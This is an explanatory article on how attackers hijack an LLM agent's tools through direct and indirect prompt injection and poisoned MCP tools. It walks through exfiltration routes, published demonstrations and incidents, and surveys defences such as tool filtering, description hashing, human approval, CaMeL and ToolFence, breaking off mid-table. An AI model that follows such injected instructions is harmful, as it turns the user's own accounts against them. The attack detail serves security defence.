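# Hijacking the tools connected to a language model: how it happens and how to defend against it

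## How a language model's tools can be turned against its user

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To make it useful for office work or programming, developers connect it to tools, which are functions that run outside the model when it calls them, for example to send a mail, fetch a web page or query a database. A model that works through a task by calling tools and reading the results is an agent. An attacker who gets text in front of the model, for instance by sending its user a mail, may be able to make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's and carry them out with the user's tools. MITRE ATLAS (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, lists this technique as AML.T0053, "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

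The running example is an office assistant with four tools, none of which looks dangerous on its own. It can read its user's mail, fetch web pages, search the company's files and send mail from the user's account.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise this morning's mail.

1. The program around the model sends it the request together with a description of every tool: a name, a sentence or two on what the tool does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool accepts. The sample tool in Anthropic's *Define tools* looks up the weather and takes a required location and an optional temperature unit. Anthropic's interface builds a system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of the conversation) out of these definitions, so the wording of a tool description enters the model's context, meaning everything the model has in front of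 it when it produces its next output.

2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the mail-reading tool and fills in its arguments. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, each call also carries an identifier, so that the program can match the result to it later. Nothing has happened in the outside world yet. A model can describe sending an email, as Anthropic explains in its advice on when to use tools, but only a tool can perform the action.

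3. The program runs the call. It logs in to the mail server with the credentials that the user granted when setting up the assistant, and the server receives an ordinary, properly authenticated request.

4. The program adds the result to the context and runs the model again. In the weather example of OpenAI's *Function calling*, the developer sends back the tool definition, the original prompt, the model's call and the call's output all together. The output can be structured data, and it can also be OpenAI's other permitted types, images and files. The model then either answers the user or writes another call, and the loop continues.

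In the fourth step, the morning's messages enter the assistant's context, and anyone who knows the user's address could have written one of them. The interface labels this text as a tool result, but the label is only one more input to the model, and nothing in the loop prevents words in a result from shaping the next call. Developers can't just remove that influence, because results are supposed to shape the next call. If a colleague's email moves a meeting to three o'clock, the assistant should use the new time. Emails also contain many requests, most of them addressed to the human reader. The model has to work out from the meaning of the text which sentences are information, which are requests, and whose requests it should act on.

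A stranger could therefore attack the office assistant by sending its user a mail that looks like a supplier's newsletter but contains, in white type on a white background, a paragraph of instructions for AI assistants. When the user asks for the summary, the assistant calls the mail-reading tool, which returns the hidden paragraph along with everything else. If the model follows the instructions, it searches the company's files for contracts, then mails them to an address in the paragraph. The user then gets a good summary. The attacker needs no password and no flaw in any of the four tools, and the user doesn't have to click on anything.

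### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection means putting instructions into a model's context that make it act in ways its developer or user did not intend. In the direct form, the person using the model is the attacker and types the instructions in. In the indirect form, the attacker puts them in something the model will read while working for somebody else, as in the newsletter attack.

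Indirect injection is the bigger worry for an assistant that serves one person, because users rarely try to harm themselves. Direct injection still matters when the assistant has access that its user lacks. MITRE ATLAS notes that agents may have tools that their users can't access directly. For example, if the file search runs under a company-wide service account, an employee can try to get the assistant to open the payroll folder.

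Neither form requires a jailbreak, which means getting a model to produce output that its developer wants it to withhold, though an attacker may use one. Sending mail is part of the office assistant's normal work, and training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't obviously help when the request looks routine.

### The 2023 demonstrations

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named the indirect form and gave it its first systematic treatment in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person at the keyboard. In the paper's threat model, the attacker has no direct access to the model and no account on the victim's system, and can only put text where the application is likely to pick it up, such as a public web page (which search-engine tricks can push up the rankings), a code package or an email. The threat model also includes text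 that a user copies from the attacker's website and pastes into a chat. For a defender, what matters is who wrote the text, so any text or image that an attacker could have written is untrusted content, however it reaches the model.

The researchers attacked three kinds of system. The first was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. To keep their injections off the public web, they hid instructions in the comments of local HTML files and had the chat sidebar of the Edge browser read the page. The second was GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types. The third was a set of test applications they built on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for searching, reading the current page, fetching a URL, reading and sending email, reading an address book, and storing notes. These tools returned prepared content and did not connect to real systems.

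Most of the evidence about hijacked tools comes from the test applications:

- An incoming mail made the model read the user's address book and send the injection on to the contacts, where another mail-reading model could pick it up in turn. This is a computer worm written in plain language.
- A model already under the attacker's control fetched new commands from a mock attacker's server before it answered the user. Repeated at every request, this amounts to remote control.
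- A model saved part of an injection to its notes. After a reset it behaved normally, until the user asked it to read the last conversation from those notes, at which point the injection took hold again.
- A short comment, hidden in the source of a Wikipedia page about Albert Einstein, made the model search for a keyword, and the search brought in a second and potentially much longer set of instructions.

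Bing Chat gave attackers less to abuse, mainly its search function. Instructions not to search often worked, but not consistently. The researchers also got the model to replace letters in its queries with lookalikes, so the query looked normal to the user but the search returned nothing useful. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but such prompts worked when they arrived through a web page. The attacks were weakest against Copilot, where injection through a code comment was possible but very sensitive to the surrounding code, and much less effective in larger applications.

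These demonstrations show that the attacks can work but give little evidence of how often they do. Greshake and colleagues left measuring success rates to later research and reported only that their prompts often worked on the first attempt. They also had no access to ChatGPT's plugins or Microsoft 365 Copilot, which were probably the closest products of the time to the office assistant. Models have changed enormously since early 2023, so the ease of those first attempts is poor evidence of how easily a current model could be attacked. But tool results still return to the same context from which the model writes its next call, which is the property the attacks relied on.

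### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew this pattern long before language models existed. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone else tricks into using that authority for them. In the textbook case, a compiler has permission to write to a system's billing file so that it can record charges. A user without access to that file names it as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites the billing records. Every permission check works correctly, because the compiler is allowed to write to the file, but the system never checks who requested the write.

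The office assistant is in the same position as the compiler. When the call to send the contracts arrives, the mail server checks whether the account is allowed to send mail, which it is. After reading forty mails and a few web pages, the model may have no reliable way to tell which text led to the call. According to MITRE ATLAS, an attacker who controls the behaviour of an agent running on a user's own machine effectively has the same access as the agent. The worst case depends on what the assistant's accounts can do, so a defender can start by listing that, without guessing what an attacker might write.

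The old remedy for confused deputies is to run each request with the authority of whoever made it, which solves only part of the problem here. If the file search runs under the employee's own account instead of a company-wide one, the employee can no longer reach the payroll folder through the assistant. But this doesn't stop the newsletter attack, because the stranger's instructions run with the user's authority, which is enough for the attack to work.

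### The ATLAS entry and its neighbours

MITRE created AML.T0053 on 25 October 2023 as "LLM Plugin Compromise". Plugins were ChatGPT's packaged sets of tools, and MITRE listed a leak of chat history through them among the 2023 incidents behind its new techniques. An older copy of the catalogue at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gives the old definition, in which adversaries use their access to a language model "to compromise connected plugins". MITRE gave the technique its present name in data release 5.0.0 of September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). The release also added 14 techniques and sub-techniques, developed with the security company Zenity, as MITRE extended the catalogue to agents.

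The new name is more accurate than "plugin compromise", which suggests a broken component. A security team that takes the old name literally will audit the plugin's code. In the newsletter attack, the audit would find nothing, because the send-mail tool sent the message it received to the address it received, as its developer intended. The attacker abused the model's standing permission to call the tool, and the current definition therefore refers to adversaries who "invoke tools the agent has access to".

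In the 2026.07 release, MITRE widened the entry again to cover applications that an agent opens indirectly, for example through a deep link, which opens an installed app at a particular screen or action. The app may then act even though nobody gave the agent a tool for it, and the step at which the user would normally confirm the action may never appear. A list of an agent's tools is therefore not necessarily a full list of what it can do. The copy of the entry in MITRE D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, is titled *AI Agent Tool Invocation* and has the new name but lacks the paragraph on links. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has also moved to monthly releases, so it helps to give the release number when citing an entry.

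Three neighbouring entries are easy to mix up with this one.

| ATLAS entry | What the attacker does | With the office assistant | Rating in 2026.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | Gets instructions into the model's context | A stranger's mail contains a paragraph for AI assistants | Realized (indirect form: Demonstrated) |
| AML.T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation | Makes the agent call a tool it already has | The assistant searches the company's files for contracts | Demonstrated |
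| AML.T0086, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Uses a tool call to carry private data out | The assistant mails the contracts to the stranger | Realized |
| AML.T0110, AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Tampers with the tool itself | The send-mail tool adds a hidden recipient to every message | Realized |

The newsletter attack runs through the first three rows in order. In tool poisoning, by contrast, the tool itself is compromised. The poisoning can be in the description that the model reads at the first step of the loop, the code that runs at the third, or the response that comes back at the fourth. Poisoned code doesn't need a hijacked model. A send-mail tool with a secret blind-copy recipient leaks mail whatever the model does. If an uncompromised tool fetches a malicious mail, MITRE ATLAS classifies that as indirect prompt injection, not poisoning. An investigator has to know which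 happened, because removing a poisoned tool doesn't stop malicious mail.

The ratings grade the evidence that a technique works, not how likely or harmful it is. "Feasible" means that it has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise (a simulated attack) or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a real attacker has used it in an incident. MITRE rates AML.T0053 as "Demonstrated" but AML.T0101, the destruction of data through an agent's tools, as "Realized". These ratings seem inconsistent, because an attacker can hardly destroy data through an agent's tools without invoking one. It therefore seems safest to read the rating of AML.T0053 as a lower bound.

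## Finding the routes from untrusted text to a harmful action

A list of what an assistant's accounts can do shows the worst harm an attacker could cause. To cause it, the attacker needs somewhere to put text that the assistant will read, and a chain of tool calls that leads from that text to the harm. A defender can work out most of these chains before testing anything, and attackers may well do the same. MITRE's *Tool Definitions*, another ATLAS entry, describes adversaries who find out which tools an agent has so that they can identify useful data sources and ways to send data out, such as email.

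### Marking the tools

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple way to start. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", picks out three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data away. If an agent has all three, an attacker may be able to use it to steal data, even when each property belongs to a different tool. The office assistant's four tools look like this:

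| Tool | Brings in untrusted content | Reads private data | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fetch web pages | Yes | No | Yes |
| Search company files | No | Yes | No |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes |

The last mark for web pages is the easiest to miss because fetching a page looks like reading. The request can also send data out, since the model writes the address it contains. If the model adds a sentence from a contract to the end of an address on the attacker's server, the server receives that sentence no matter what page it returns.

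An exfiltration route, a way to get private data out to an attacker, combines one "yes" from each column. Two entries, two sources of private data and two exits make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes. The newsletter attack uses one of them, entering by mail, taking contracts from the files and leaving by mail. Removing the send-mail tool would leave four routes. Removing web fetching would leave two, because it is both an entry and an exit. No routes remain only when at least one column has no "yes" left.

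Some of the marks depend on how people use the tools. If employees save suppliers' documents among the company's files, the file search also brings in untrusted content, and the count rises to 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. Exits are harder to spot. Willison counts anything that can make a web request as an exit, including loading an image or offering the user a link, so the chat window that displays the assistant's answer may be one even though no one lists it as a tool.

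*Security Advisory*, from security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, gives an example from the workplace chat service Slack. An agent that can post only to a private channel can still leak data to outsiders, because Slack fetches the links in a message to build previews. If a link's address contains private data, fetching it sends that data to whoever runs the linked server.

The agent in that example used a Slack server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard. Willison worries that MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources. When researchers found exfiltration routes in products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the vendors usually blocked the way data got out, but no vendor is responsible for a combination a user has assembled.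 A single server can also have all three properties. GitHub's official server could read public issues, which anyone can file. It could also read private code repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data. So it makes sense to mark each function a server offers rather than the server as a whole.

### Harm without exfiltration

The three properties are a test for theft. A hijacked model can also delete data, publish content or make payments, which requires only a way for untrusted text to reach the model and a tool that can change something. MITRE's ATLAS entry *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers any agent tool that can alter data.

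The office assistant's table therefore needs a fourth column, "can change something". Sending mail gets a "yes", because a stranger's mail could make the assistant write to the accounts department from the user's address and ask it to pay the next invoice into a different bank account. In this attack, the assistant reads no private files and its message never leaves the company. Fetching a page also gets a "yes" if opening a link can confirm a booking or cancel a subscription. Two entries and two tools that can change something make four of these shorter routes, all of which may still be open after a team has closed every exit for data. A payment tool would add two more.

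### Instructions in what a tool returns

The attacks by Greshake and colleagues on mail and address books ran on test applications with prepared data. In May 2023 Rehberger showed the same kind of attack on a live product. The first clue was a flight search. When ChatGPT read a certain web page, text on the page set off the Expedia plugin without any further action by the user, so the output of one plugin could trigger another. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* extends this to private data, using the WebPilot plugin, which fetched web pages, and the Zapier plugin, which could read the user's mail:

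1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page.
2. The user asks ChatGPT to open the page with WebPilot, and the instructions enter the context.
3. The model calls Zapier, gets the user's latest mail and summarises it.
4. It adds the summary to the end of an address on the attacker's server.
5. It calls WebPilot again to fetch that address, and the summary arrives at the server.

On the office assistant's map, this is the route from a web page to mail to a web request. The attacker only needs to control some of the page's content, such as a comment. Zapier responded by adding a confirmation step.

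Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* describes a chain that is easier to overlook. A web page read through WebPilot caused Chat With Code, a plugin with access to the user's GitHub account, to make all of the user's private repositories public. Anyone could then download the code, so no tool had to send it anywhere. Someone checking Chat With Code for the three properties might easily leave the exit column blank.

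Rehberger counted 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth, a standard way for a user to let one service act in their account at another. Rehberger sampled a few and found more that were open to this kind of attack. The 51 plugins probably had enough access to be worth checking, but they were not necessarily all vulnerable.

Coding agents can be attacked in the same way, and the harm can be greater because many of them can run commands on a developer's machine. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) shows this with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Websites that use Sentry contain a public key that visitors' browsers use to send error reports, and anyone can copy the key and file a false report. The researchers filed reports containing a made-up fix formatted like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks a coding agent to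 fix the open errors, the agent fetches the false report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the recommended code with the developer's full privileges, so the attacker never has to access the developer's systems directly. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agents did this even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data.

Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning that their keys could be used to submit false reports, but not all of them necessarily have a coding agent reading those reports. In its summary, Tenet also counts more than 100 agents that acted on injected errors in controlled testing, with confirmed runs at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes these as assistants at more than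 100 companies, but the count of agents seems the safer figure. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in the problem looking large, but the attack chain is plausible and Sentry added a content filter in response.

Untrusted text can also reach a coding agent through a project's own files. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports the same outcome from a rogue AGENTS.md, the file in which a project keeps its instructions for coding agents. Agents are supposed to follow that file, so a developer who downloads a stranger's project also gives their agent the stranger's instructions.

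### Poisoned tools

The map so far leaves out tools that are themselves malicious. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the name "tool poisoning attacks" for attacks that use such tools on 1 April 2025. Six days later, the company published a demonstration, *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025).

In the demonstration, a user connects an agent to a genuine WhatsApp server and to an attacker's server, which offers a tool that returns a random fact of the day. The user reads the tool's description, sees nothing wrong and approves it. The next time the attacker's server starts, it supplies a different description containing instructions about the WhatsApp tool. The agent's software doesn't tell the user about the change. When the user next sends a WhatsApp message, the agent sends it to the attacker's number with the chat history attached.

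The agent never calls the fact tool. The attack needs only the tool's description, which is already in the context, so isolating the malicious server's code would not have helped. The software asked the user to confirm the message, but the confirmation box showed a phone number with no name, and the chat history was hidden unless the user scrolled right.

Two days later Invariant Labs added a version of the attack that needs no malicious server. The attacker sends the victim a WhatsApp message, the agent reads it when it lists recent chats, and the victim's contacts leak through the same channel as before. This version took more work because the researchers had to fit the text to the format of the tool's output. They also suspected that models give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions. One experiment is weak evidence, but if they were right, an attacker's text is more likely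 to work in a tool description than in an email. Any tool from an outside supplier therefore gets a "yes" for untrusted content on the map, even if it only returns trivia. Adding the fact tool to the office assistant would raise the number of exfiltration routes from 8 to 12.

Real attackers have used poisoned tools too. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool*, the ATLAS entry on supply-chain attacks through tools, records that adversaries used a poisoned MCP server to steal private user data, citing the security company Koi, which found the server. The server, a package called postmark-mcp, let an assistant send mail through the delivery service Postmark. A developer had copied Postmark's official code and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025 according to The Hacker News (2025),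 added a line that sent a blind copy of every mail to the developer's server.

Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were stolen from about 300 organisations. Apart from the 1,500 weekly downloads, the inputs to this estimate are guesses, including the assumption that a fifth of those downloads were in active use. The evidence for the theft itself is much stronger. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

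The Postmark theft didn't need a hijacked model, so a map of routes for untrusted text would not have shown it. A defender also has to check each tool's code, and recheck it at every update.

A more recent campaign does target the model. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an MCP server that attackers were spreading through GitHub pull requests in August 2026. The server offers to format and summarise text, but after three tool calls it changes the instructions it returns and directs the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the machine's command history. Real attackers were thus using a method close to the delayed switch that Invariant Labs had demonstrated 16 months earlier.

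Malicious AI tools are also becoming common. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the security company ESET counted thousands of them in open repositories in its review of the first half of 2026.

### The program around the model

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to write any text for the model. Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic browser extension that can act in the accounts its user has logged in to. In April 2026 the security company LayerX found that any other extension could send prompts to Claude for Chrome, because it trusted anything sent from the claude.ai website, even by scripts that another extension had placed there. Anthropic then restricted outside callers to nine fixed tasks.

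In July 2026 another company, Manifold Security, published a way for other extensions to start those nine tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), another installed extension that can run scripts on claude.ai creates the button that starts a task, labels it with the chosen task, and simulates a click. Browsers mark simulated clicks as such, but Claude for Chrome doesn't check the mark and opens with the matching prompt already loaded. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Another can change sales records in Salesforce, as TechRadar notes, which would do harm without exfiltrating data.

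With the default settings, the user still has to click an approval box before the task runs. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", it runs immediately. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 of the extension and confirmed that the check was missing. There was no patch as of 14 July. The flaw is in the extension's code, so the choice of Claude model made no difference.

Manifold classes this as indirect prompt injection, which seems a loose fit because Anthropic wrote the prompt. The attacker chooses when a task starts but not its wording, and the forged click doesn't by itself send the user's mail to anyone. It could still make other attacks easier. In the newsletter attack, the stranger has to wait until the user asks for a summary, but a malicious extension could use a forged click to start the reading soon after the planted mail arrives.

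Manifold also found that a setting in the address of the extension's side panel turns off every permission check. Only the extension can currently build that address, so the setting is dangerous only if another bug exposes it. Given both findings, a defender's map should also list everything that can start a task or change the assistant's permissions, which might include other extensions, links and scheduled jobs.

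### Evidence of real attacks

Apart from Postmark and Deadbugz, the cases with a known origin so far are researchers' demonstrations. To see what real attackers were doing, Google searched for typical injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes in two to three billion web pages a month. Google's Gemini model judged the matches, and researchers reviewed the results by hand. They found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and attempts to keep AI systems away from a site. A few pages contained attempts to steal data. Some contained commands to delete all the files on a user's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

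The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Press coverage made the attacks sound more advanced than they were. Help Net Security's headline, *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, is stronger than Google's own conclusion that attackers had not yet used the published research at scale. The search could also have missed attacks, because it looked for known phrases, the archive leaves out most social media, and no web crawl includes private mail, which is the most exposed way into an office assistant.

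*Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reported some more serious attempts in March 2026. Live pages contained instructions to delete a database, buy a subscription and approve a scam advertisement. The scam page had 24 separate injection attempts, many invisible to a human reader. However, Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker wanted, and it knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled a working ad checker. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that by July the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text that pushed agents towards cryptocurrency payments. Many of these attackers wanted an action, not private data, so a defender who checks only for exfiltration would miss them.

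Criminals have also begun to sell tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for AI agents. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. An invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it, so a calendar tool belongs in the untrusted column. The products are still experimental. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would process the text in one of the PDFs, and it noted that the vast majority of reports on prompt injection still come from research and speculation.

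On these cases alone, MITRE's rating of AML.T0053 as "Demonstrated" rather than "Realized" is still defensible, though only just. The Postmark theft was real, but the attacker never controlled the model, so it fits better under tool poisoning. The web pages and the criminal tools are evidence of attempts. Deadbugz comes closest to justifying "Realized", because real attackers are directing agents to use their own tools against their users, and one confirmed victim would be enough for the higher rating. Researchers are clearly no longer the only people attempting this.

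## Limiting what a hijacked model can do

Since attackers are already trying to hijack agents, builders should plan for an attack that succeeds. A hijacked model can act only through the program around it, and that program can block its actions. OpenAI advises companies that their authorisation controls must keep working even when agents are "mistaken or misaligned". The easiest place to start is the tools themselves.

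### Fewer tools, narrower rights

A model can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out that the potential damage from an agent's failure grows directly with the permissions its user has granted. But without a tool, the model can't do the tasks that need it, so some systems restrict tools separately for each task. Before the model reads anything untrusted, it picks the tools that the user's request calls for, and the program withholds the rest. If the user asked for a summary of the morning's mail, the office assistant would keep only the mail-reading tool, and the newsletter attack couldn't make it search files or send anything.

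*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested this kind of filter on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted attacks. With Qwen3-max as the model, the filter cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts that make the model carry out the attacker's action) from 21.2% to 1.5%. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 66.3% to 48.3%, probably because it often becomes clear only midway through a task which tools the agent needs. The filter does nothing against an attack that uses only the tools the task requires, for example when the user asks the assistant to read new mail and reply to it.

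The remaining tools should have no more access than they need. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists this as mitigation AML.M0028, under which a shared tool takes on the permissions and restrictions of the agent calling it. This only helps if the agent's own permissions are narrow, so under mitigation AML.M0027 an agent acting for a user should get no permission that the user wouldn't get.

The user's rights are only an upper limit on what the assistant should be allowed to do. An assistant that answers questions about contracts may need to read only one folder, even if its user can edit the whole drive. Narrowing its rights mostly takes extra set-up work. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, puts agents with blanket access to tools at the lowest of its maturity levels for tool security, and agents with their own identity and scoped permissions one level up. Narrow rights reduce the damage but don't stop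 the newsletter attack.

For coding agents, MITRE also recommends sandboxes, which are isolated environments with limited network access that the builder recreates from a clean copy before each run. In the false Sentry report attack, a sandbox could have kept the attacker's code away from the rest of the developer's machine, but it would not have protected any login keys the agent needed for its work. The security company Sophos notes that a sandboxed agent with internet access can still leak secrets it legitimately holds.

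### Vetting tools and fixing what was approved

Someone should read a third-party tool's description and code before connecting it, and the program should then detect any change. The usual method is to store a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved description that changes if even one character does. The program recomputes the hash each time it connects to the server and disables the tool if it doesn't match the stored one. Aviatrix, another security company, lists a changed hash as a sign of tool poisoning. This check would have detected the swapped description in the WhatsApp demonstration.

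The check has to run while the assistant is in use. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* warns that scanning a company's software dependencies does not show tools that change outside the company's deployment process.

A hash of the description doesn't cover the code behind it. If the server is an installed package, the builder can also pin its version. A company that had stayed on an earlier version of postmark-mcp would have avoided the theft. If someone else hosts the server, the operator can change the code at any time without changing the description. The Deadbugz server, with its delayed switch, might also have passed a check of its description. Pinning versions means someone must review every update, and a slow review delays security patches as well as malicious changes.

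### Human approval

The program can also pause before a risky tool call and ask the user to approve it. Zapier responded to Rehberger's 2023 attack on ChatGPT by requiring an authenticated confirmation, meaning that the user had to prove who they were. According to Embrace The Red, an attacker could otherwise instruct ChatGPT to click any confirmation link that appeared inside the chat. A hijacked model can write "yes" or open a link, but it can't approve anything in a separate window that none of its tools can reach.

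The confirmation window should show the tool call that will run, including the full recipient address, the whole message and any attachments. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the window left the stolen chat history out of view. The program should take what it displays from the call itself, not from the model's description, which the attacker may control.

Frequent permission prompts soon stop being useful. Willison (2023) predicted in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that users would learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's experience that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. Most prompts are presumably legitimate, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. But it means that a rare malicious request arrives after a long run of harmless ones.

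MITRE therefore suggests matching the amount of approval to the consequences of the action. Another of its mitigations, AML.M0030, restricts automatic tool calls once untrusted data has entered the context. That would hardly reduce the number of approval requests from an office assistant, which reads strangers' mail all day. Automatically approving low-risk actions would reduce them, but Willison is nervous about this because attackers will look for harmful actions that the system has classed as low-risk.

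The user has to approve each risky call, including its arguments, because a tool approved once at installation can later be misused through another tool's description. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the fact tool did its harm by redirecting a different tool, which the user also trusted. CrowdStrike warns that such "tool shadowing" can push agents into deleting production data or changing configurations.

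### Separating reading from acting

Another approach is to make sure that the model with the tools never reads untrusted text. Willison proposed this in 2023, using two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. For a mail summary, it works like this:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model, which has the tools.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest mail. The controller fetches it and stores it under a name such as VAR1, without showing the text to the privileged model.
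3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the user reads the summary.

Hidden instructions in the mail can spoil the summary, but they can't reach the privileged model, which calls the tools. That model may see the quarantined model's output only when software can check it completely, as with a choice from a fixed list of categories. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through ruins the protection. A malicious summary can also trick the user into copying private data into an attacker's website.

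An attacker can also exploit the data that the quarantined model returns. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then follows the right plan but sends the document to the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, walks through a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send Bob a reminder:

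1. The privileged model sees only the request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from the email, the quarantined model extracts it in a required format, here an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. Bob's address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted.
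5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as Python functions. If the policy for sending mail allows only trusted recipients, the interpreter can ask the user about an unknown address.

CaMeL would stop the newsletter attack at the first step, because a plan for summarising mail contains no file search and the newsletter can't add one.

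*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the original AgentDojo tests, with comparable task performance. Later tests by other researchers found similar security but much worse task performance. In Li and colleagues' test with Qwen3-max, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed 43.1% of ordinary tasks, against 66.3% with no defence. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In Li and colleagues' timing test, CaMeL took an average of 81.7 seconds per task, against 6.3 without a defence.

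These researchers were testing CaMeL as a rival to their own systems, so they had less reason to tune it. The set-up matters a lot because the privileged model writes its program before it has seen any tool output, so it needs to know in advance what that output will look like. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave this information out, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that it had to be added for both its own tests and the original ones. A builder should expect to add it once for each tool.

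The policies are essential. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with policy checks switched off, and in one category 138 of 141 attacks succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but task completion fell sharply. The tests without policies also revealed a way around the two-model design. When the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file specified.

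Someone has to write and maintain those policies, and the user may get another prompt for every unknown recipient. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the two-model design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and kept up to 57% of their performance. An attacker can also exploit choices within the plan. If a plan allows for several situations, a malicious page can make the quarantined model report whichever one leads to the actions the attacker wants, even though the plan allows every step.

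### When the tool is right but the argument is wrong

The false address for Bob is one example of a wider class of attack in which the agent calls the tool the user expected but with a value the attacker chose. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 144 test cases of this kind in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 93.06% of them on Qwen3.6-27B and 57.64% on GPT-4o. CaMeL with its policies cut the success rate on Qwen3.6-27B to 0.69%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 90.28% to 43.75%.

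ToolFence, the system by Li and colleagues, is designed to keep most of this protection without making the agent follow a fixed plan. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and a tool result contains an instruction to pay the same amount to an attacker, Mallory.

1. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads only the user's request and a reviewed list of tools. It writes a permission for one payment, with the recipient and amount fixed to the user's values.
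2. The agent works as usual and may read untrusted text.
3. Ordinary software checks every call it proposes. The tool, the stage of the task and the arguments must match a permission that still has a use left, so the payment to Mallory fails.
4. If the agent needs a step that no permission covers, an isolated model reviews the request and can grant a new permission. The agent then has to propose the call again.

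Some values have to come from a tool's output instead of the user's request. If the user says to pay the recipient named in a bill, the permission records which field of which tool's output the account number must come from. An account number from an unrelated message then fails the check. Tool output can supply a value, but it can never create a permission. Poisoned tool descriptions can't create one either, because the software works from the reviewed list even if the descriptions mislead the agent.

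Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. In their results for Qwen3-max, each cell shows the attack success rate followed by the share of ordinary tasks completed.

| Benchmark | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (instructions in tool results) | 21.2% / 66.3% | 0.0% / 43.1% | 0.0% / 64.3% |
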